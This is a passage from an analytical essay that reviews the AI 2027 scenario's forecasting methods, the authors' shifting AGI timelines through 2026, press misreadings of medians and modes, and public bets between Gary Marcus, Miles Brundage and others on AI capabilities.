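The forecasters preferred their second method, which starts from RE-Bench, METR's set of research-engineering tasks. They estimated when AI would match the best humans on those tasks, then how much longer AI would need to reach a long enough time horizon. Finally, they added time for the gaps between tests and real work and adjusted for AI's help with research.

Tests do need such a correction. In Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed*, a speaker points out that models mastered GPQA, a set of hard science questions from late 2023, in about two years, and that AI systems still can't do plenty of things. But the forecasters had little data on how long it takes to close the gaps, so they relied on judgement for that estimate.

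titotal found that the RE-Bench part was mostly judgement too. Lifland and Jurkovic had fitted an S-shaped curve to past scores, after guessing its upper limit, and the curve suggested that AI would match the best humans between early 2026 and early 2027. The simulation didn't use that result. It used each forecaster's own range, which for Lifland ran from September 2025 to January 2031. Lifland said the curve had informed his estimate and defended adjusting it by intuition, but he agreed that it might be better to drop RE-Bench altogether.

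Marcus praised this supplement as thoughtful but wrote that it shows only that superhuman coding could arrive in 2027, and that just one of its three forecasts gives that a 50% chance. He read the graph correctly. If anything, he was generous, because once the forecasters allowed for factors outside their models, none of them thought arrival in 2027 was more likely than not.

### The debate

Marcus, Kokotajlo and Dan Hendrycks debated much of this in person on Machine Learning Street Talk in June 2025. Marcus argued that AI still had not solved problems he described in 2001. According to a viewer's account in *Roundup of recent interviews on AI*, he pointed out that a six-year-old can learn the rules of chess, while OpenAI's o3 model would sometimes make a queen jump over a knight. He also said that language models fail at larger versions of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs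 between pegs, because they don't learn the general solution.

Kokotajlo answered that he couldn't solve large versions in his head either, and would need tools. When Hendrycks objected to treating intelligence as a single quantity, Kokotajlo said he had never done so, and that the benchmarks-and-gaps method covered the missing abilities. Hendrycks mostly sided with Marcus on what AI couldn't yet do, and singled out visual intelligence. Results in *Humanity's First Exam* 17 months later supported his choice, with visual perception accounting for 73% of the wrong answers.

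Kokotajlo's point about tools has mattered more in practice, because agents now write and run programs to do what the model alone does badly. Marcus sees this as support for his view. In Antithesis' *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will Wilson* (2026), he argues that AI companies have quietly added symbolic methods to products such as Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, while still claiming in public that scaling is enough. He may be right about why these products work, but AI 2027 doesn't require OpenBrain to use a pure language model, so this is a poor objection to the scenario.

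The two agreed more about the near future. Marcus expected AI to be only slightly behind the scenario by the end of 2025. He thought AI was already a good apprentice at coding but would not match Jeff Dean, one of Google's most celebrated engineers, within a decade.

### The pace in 2026

In summer 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated that AI was progressing at 70–90% of the scenario's speed. For each quantity it used from AI 2027's numerical predictions, the team compared the actual rate of change with the rate in the scenario, then combined the results. The estimate is a range because the result depends on which measures the team includes and how it combines them.

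The AI 2027 team graded its own predictions, and some of its choices matter. It left out older predictions about test scores and computing power, as well as the budget of the leading Chinese company, for which it lacked data. The speed-up of AI research scored much lower than most of the other measures, partly because the team now thinks AI was helping less in early 2025 than it had assumed. A survey measure of public attention to AI had not changed. The political predictions were further off: the team saw no sign that China had merged its AI projects, as it does in the scenario by mid-2026.

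Even so, 70–90% is a good result for a forecast that Marcus called fiction, and it fits his guess of "slightly behind" better than his mentions of decades. But that figure covers only the years before AI is supposed to take over AI research.

### Whether AI speeds up AI research

AI 2027 says very little about how Agent-4 is created, beyond attributing it to the work of earlier Agents. Marcus complains that Agent-4's own "algorithmic strides" also go unexplained. No forecaster can describe discoveries that nobody has made yet, but outsiders can check whether AI is becoming able to make them.

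Part of that ability is choosing which experiments to run, which AI researchers call research taste. The AI Futures Project's summer update cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at choosing experiments for tasks with checkable results. In response, Lifland raised his estimate of how fast AI's research taste improves, while Kokotajlo did not change his, which was already higher. In the scenario, AI only starts to get good at choosing experiments in mid-2027.

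So far, AI seems to have sped up research less than coding. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated that it had increased AI research labour as a whole by a factor of 1.7, compared with Kokotajlo's estimate of a doubling for coding alone. The pace of research should rise by a factor of less than 1.7, because experiments also need computing power. In AI 2027, OpenBrain's algorithmic research is already 50% faster in early 2026, and the AI Futures Project accepts that actual progress is behind the scenario on this measure.

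The team's forecasting model originally left out the time it takes to train a new AI model. A better algorithm helps only after the company has trained a new model with it. When the team added this delay in summer 2026, very fast intelligence explosions became less likely in the forecast.

Marcus said in May 2025 that it would be astounding if agents contributed fundamentally new ideas to AI by the end of that year. None of these figures shows that they have, so this doubt has held up better than his doubts about coding. Faster coding and well-chosen experiments help people pursue ideas, but in the scenario Agent-4 has to come up with its own.

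## The changing dates and the bets

In November 2025, seven months after *AI 2027* came out, Kokotajlo wrote on X that things seemed to be going "somewhat slower" than in the scenario. He said the authors' timelines had been longer than 2027 at publication and were now a bit longer still. He now usually said "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though". Sriram Krishnan, a White House policy adviser, objected to the title. Marcus said that the scenario's co-creator had "officially" postponed it, and that Kokotajlo "is now with me in thinking we probably won't see AGI this decade".

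Marcus was right that the forecast had slipped. Kokotajlo's median estimate for the arrival of AGI was 2028 when the scenario was published. By August it was the end of 2029, and by November it was about 2030. His estimate had moved back roughly two years in seven months, which is a bad result for any forecaster.

Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI was 2030. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, a January 2026 AI Futures Project post that collects the authors' past statements, treats a year given without a month as the middle of that year. On that reading, Kokotajlo gave AGI slightly less than a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2029 and slightly more than 50% by the end of 2030. Whether he now agreed with Marcus that it would "probably" miss this decade depends on whether the decade ends in 2029 or 2030.

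Marcus went further in the same post, writing that AGI is not coming in Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029, "and never was". Kokotajlo's message does not support this claim, because someone whose median is 2030 can easily give AGI a substantial chance of arriving before the term ends.

### Did the title mislead people?

On 22 November, Kokotajlo and colleagues added the note about their modal and median years to their site. They had made this distinction before the criticism. A footnote on the front page already mentioned the later medians, and Alexander subtitled his launch post on Astral Codex Ten "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". Kokotajlo had moved his own median from 2027 to 2028 in February 2025, mainly because of Lifland and Jurkovic's benchmarks-and-gaps argument. On AXRP, Lifland made a slightly weaker claim for 2027, saying the team saw it as one of the most likely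 years, or close to the modal one.

Most people don't read footnotes. Douthat (2025) interviewed Kokotajlo for the *New York Times* in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, which ran under the headline "The Forecast for 2027? Total A.I. Domination".

The team had chosen the title after surveying its members. Kokotajlo's first choice was "What 2027 Looks Like", his second was "Crunchtime 2027", and his third was "What Superintelligence Looks Like". He now thinks only the third would have been an improvement, though its proposed web address, superintelligence2027.com, still included the year. Yudkowsky, who shares the team's fears about AI, thought the title sacrificed credibility in 2027 for attention in 2025. Kokotajlo replied that the team would probably have changed it if Yudkowsky had complained in time.

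The title "AI 2027" misled people, and the authors could have foreseen that. It's harder to argue that it misled Marcus, because by May 2025 he had read the supplement on dates and reported its forecasts correctly.

### The "delay" to 2034

The project's new forecasting model, published in December 2025, led to another round of news stories. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* put autonomous coding in the early 2030s, "as opposed to 2027", and superintelligence in 2034. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* gave the same dates and called 2027 a "central estimate", a term that fits a median better than a mode.

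The AI Futures Project complained about similar stories in the *Guardian*, the *Independent* and other papers. Reporters had compared the year the authors had previously considered most likely with the date the new model produces when every input takes its median value, which is a different kind of number. The invented forecaster from the first section had a mode of 2027 and a median of 2029. A reporter who compared the old mode with a new median would announce a two-year delay even if the forecaster hadn't changed any probabilities.

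The papers also mistakenly presented dates based on Lifland's inputs as Kokotajlo's. The model's website showed those dates by default.

On a like-for-like comparison, Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved back about two and a half years between April 2025 and January 2026, from 2028 to December 2030. Lifland's moved back about three and a half years, from 2031 to January 2035. The papers were right that the forecasts had moved later but exaggerated by how much. The project admitted that the comparison was tricky because it hadn't displayed its old medians or its new mode very prominently, and it changed the website's default to Kokotajlo's inputs.

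### The forecasts by date

For Kokotajlo and Lifland, the table uses the project's definition of AGI, which is AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. This is a somewhat lower bar than the one for the superhuman coder.

| Date of forecast | Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
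|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Kokotajlo | AGI | Median 2028 |
| April 2025 | Lifland | Superhuman coder | Median 2030 |
| April 2025 | Lifland | AGI | Median 2031 |
| July 2025 | Lifland | AGI | Median 2033 |
| August 2025 | Kokotajlo | AGI | Median end of 2029 |
| November 2025 | Kokotajlo | AGI | Median around 2030 |
| November 2025 | Lifland | AGI | Median 2035 |
| November 2025 | Marcus | AGI | Probably not this decade |
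| January 2026 | Kokotajlo | AGI | Median December 2030 |
| January 2026 | Lifland | AGI | Median January 2035 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | Median mid-2028 (previously late 2029) |
| April 2026 | Lifland | Automated Coder | Median mid-2030 (previously early 2032) |
| November 2026 | Kokotajlo | Full automation of AI research | Slightly above 50% in 2027 |
| November 2026 | Kokotajlo | Intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert | Above 50% before 2029 |
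| December 2026 | Marcus | AGI | Not in 2027 |

Even the AGI rows are a little imprecise. Kokotajlo's April 2025 entry, for example, is based on a statement about when he expected the intelligence explosion.

Sceptics often complain that AGI stays the same distance away however much time passes. Kokotajlo's forecasts from December 2022 to January 2026 fit that complaint. His median was 2027 at the start of that period, about four and a half years away, and at the end it was still nearly five years away. Lifland's forecasts don't fit it, because his median moved from 2060 in 2021 to 2050 in mid-2022 and 2038 in January 2024. Even after the delays of 2025, he expected AGI decades sooner than he had in 2021.

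### Back towards 2027

Both men moved their dates earlier again during 2026. In the April revision, they moved their dates for the Automated Coder earlier by well over a year, and in the summer revision they moved their dates slightly earlier still.

The summer revision included a simple calculation. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making programmers twice as fast, a gain of 1 over their speed without it. He thought this gain was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a speed-up of 20, or a gain of 19. Going from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, which gives a date of spring 2028.

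The date depends heavily on the starting point. If AI was speeding programmers up by only 4%, the bottom of METR's range, the gain has to grow from 0.04 to 19, which takes almost nine doublings and puts the date in spring 2030. Kokotajlo treated 4% as roughly a lower bound. He was also reassured that extrapolating AI companies' revenue and METR's time horizons gave much the same date, but he had chosen the inputs for all three methods.

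The team's forecasts now also assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. This makes them clearer, but if governments do intervene, a missed date will no longer count as evidence against the forecasts.

By November, Kokotajlo had moved his forecast even earlier. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, brought him together with Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. Kokotajlo said the full automation of AI research was slightly more likely than not to happen in 2027. Seven months earlier, he had expected the Automated Coder, an easier milestone, in mid-2028. He put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 above 50%, while Erdil put it at around 20% and gave 2040 as his median for full automation. Patel summarized Kokotajlo as expecting superintelligence in 2027, which is rather more definite than Kokotajlo's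 forecast for AI research.

A year after Marcus declared the scenario postponed, its lead author was more confident about 2027 than he had been when he published it.

### What Marcus expects

Marcus's position has barely changed. In a September post, *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) rejected the idea that AI would wipe out humanity by 2030. He wrote that machines are not superintelligent yet, though this is "presumably true eventually", and that he doesn't believe they are trying to take over or will be any time soon. In December he told an audience in Dubai that his number one prediction was that AGI would not arrive in 2027, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *NYU profesöründen "2027'de yapay genel zekaya ulaşılamayacak" öngörüsü*.

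That prediction is bolder than it was in 2025, when the AI 2027 authors' medians were later than 2027. Marcus and Kokotajlo now disagree about 2027 itself. Marcus's claim is also stronger in one respect because his definition of AGI requires flexibility and reliability comparable to a human's, while the project's definition requires the ability of top experts.

Marcus doesn't give a probability for his own forecast. "Probably" not this decade could mean 55% or 99%, and nobody can score the forecast properly without knowing which. The omission is odd, because he criticised *AI 2027* for not putting a probability on every branch.

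### The bets on AI 2027

A bet would help, but Marcus and Kokotajlo don't seem to have made one with each other, or to have offered one. The AI 2027 team invited sceptics to bet against it, and in spring 2025 Kokotajlo and colleagues had confirmed two takers:

- Diego Basch bet $100 at even odds that AI would not reach the superhuman coder milestone by the end of 2028. Guillermo Rauch will judge.
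- Jan Kulveit bet that *AI 2027* would turn out less accurate than Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast, "What 2026 Looks Like", as of April 2028. The team wins $800 if the new scenario is as accurate and pays $100 if it isn't. The judges will come from a list that includes Mowshowitz, the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, and the top three AIs of the day.

The first bet suited Kokotajlo better than Lifland, whose median for the superhuman coder was 2030. In the second, the team breaks even if the scenario has just a one-in-nine chance of being as accurate as the older forecast, a 2021 blog post. Yet the team member who wrote the announcement complained that the bet was "basically giving money away to Jan". Taken literally, this means he thought the chance was below one in nine.

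The team also worried that most of the offers depended on the same question, whether an intelligence explosion would happen in 2027–28. The team preferred conditional bets about what would happen if one did.

### Marcus against Brundage

Marcus's main bet is older than the scenario. On 30 December 2024 he and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, chose ten tasks. If AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage picks. Otherwise Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus picks.

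Let *p* be the chance that AI manages eight. Brundage's average result is 2,000*p* − 20,000(1 − *p*), or 22,000*p* − 20,000 dollars. This is zero when *p* is 10/11, so he breaks even at about a 91% chance of winning. At any lower chance, Marcus comes out ahead on average. If the chance were 50%, Marcus's side would gain an average of $9,000. Marcus could therefore believe that Brundage would probably win and still be right to accept.

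In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Marcus and Brundage say that the odds reflect Brundage's confidence and that readers should not infer Marcus's beliefs from them. Both also promise to donate their own stakes whatever happens, so the winner gets to choose where all $22,000 goes. In January 2025, 54 forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance.

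The rules are more lenient toward AI than the list of tasks suggests. A panel of judges will decide whether each task is technically feasible at modest cost (the two men suggest $1 million of computing power and ten person-weeks of work). No one needs to have built a product that does the task. The systems can be partly tailored to each task, but they can't be ten completely separate systems.

The judges won't rule until the bet ends, so the right-hand column here is an estimate:

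| Task | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Follow a new film, including its twists and jokes, and answer questions about it | Close, though vision is still a weak point |
| Do the same with a new novel | Probably feasible; consistency is the main doubt |
| Write obituaries of *New York Times* quality without inventing facts | Plausible with careful checking |
| Learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours and solve original puzzles in it | Probably not yet |
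| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Probably feasible, since software can look up each case |
| Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description | Length is no longer the obstacle; "bug-free" is |
| Write Pulitzer-calibre books, with little or no human help | No clear example |
| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays, with little or no human help | No clear example |
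| Make Nobel-calibre discoveries, with little or no human help | Arguable, depending on whether mathematics counts |
| Turn arbitrary written proofs into a form a computer can check | Close or feasible; the suggested pass mark is 20 papers out of 20 |

Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage, and most of the media*, is much harsher, putting the number of tasks that AI has solved at "approximately zero". He mentioned invented facts and Pulitzer-worthy writing but didn't go through the list. His count looks too low under the rules he agreed to, because $1 million buys many attempts and a lot of checking. It would be defensible if "solved" meant that an ordinary chatbot succeeds every time.

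Mathematics has changed the most since he made the bet. AI now proves famous open theorems and supplies many of its proofs in computer-checkable form. *hurtling through 2026*, a review of the year's progress, reports that several systems earned perfect scores at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, a year after all of them had failed its hardest problem. The same review found that AI still could not write an excellent ten-hour text adventure from a one-paragraph prompt, which is consistent with the lack of Pulitzer candidates. Erdil expects AI to be able to beat any game on Steam, the main online shop for PC games, by the end of 2027, though that would not show how quickly it learned them.

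Brundage can miss only two tasks and still win. Even if AI does everything else, he needs at least one of the Pulitzer book, the Oscar screenplay and the Nobel-calibre discovery. The discovery looks like his best chance, but he also needs AI to do almost every other task, so Marcus is still the favourite. *2025 in AI predictions* also records Marcus's forecast that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025.

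### The offers to Musk

Marcus proposed a much larger bet in 2022, after Elon Musk said he expected AGI by 2029. In *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, he offered to bet $100,000 that AI would fail at least three of five tasks in 2029. Four of the tasks later went into the Brundage bet: understanding films, understanding novels, writing bug-free code and converting proofs. The fifth was working as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen. In June 2024 Marcus added that a single system would have to do three of the tasks for him to lose.

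*Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong* (Wadhwa and Marcus, 2022) reported that Vivek Wadhwa, a technology writer, had matched the stake and that other backers had brought the total to $500,000. The futurist Kevin Kelly offered to host the bet, but Musk never replied.

He might have won, because this list doesn't require Pulitzer- or Oscar-calibre work, and an AI that handled novels, code and proofs would be enough, even if it couldn't cook. Those three tasks look feasible or close now, with three years to go, although "reliably" and "bug-free" leave room for argument. In January 2025, Metaculus gave a 96% chance that more than two of Marcus's proposed achievements would arrive before 2030, and an 83% chance that Marcus would win his bet against Brundage.

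Marcus later made a safer offer. In April 2024 Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any single human by around the end of 2025, and Marcus offered to bet him $1 million that it would not be. Marcus writes in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI* that the investor Damion Hankejh raised the offer to $10 million. Musk ignored that offer too, and his prediction failed. In August 2026 Musk predicted that AI would be superhuman at everything digital by the end of 2027. Marcus offered another $1 million and again got no answer.
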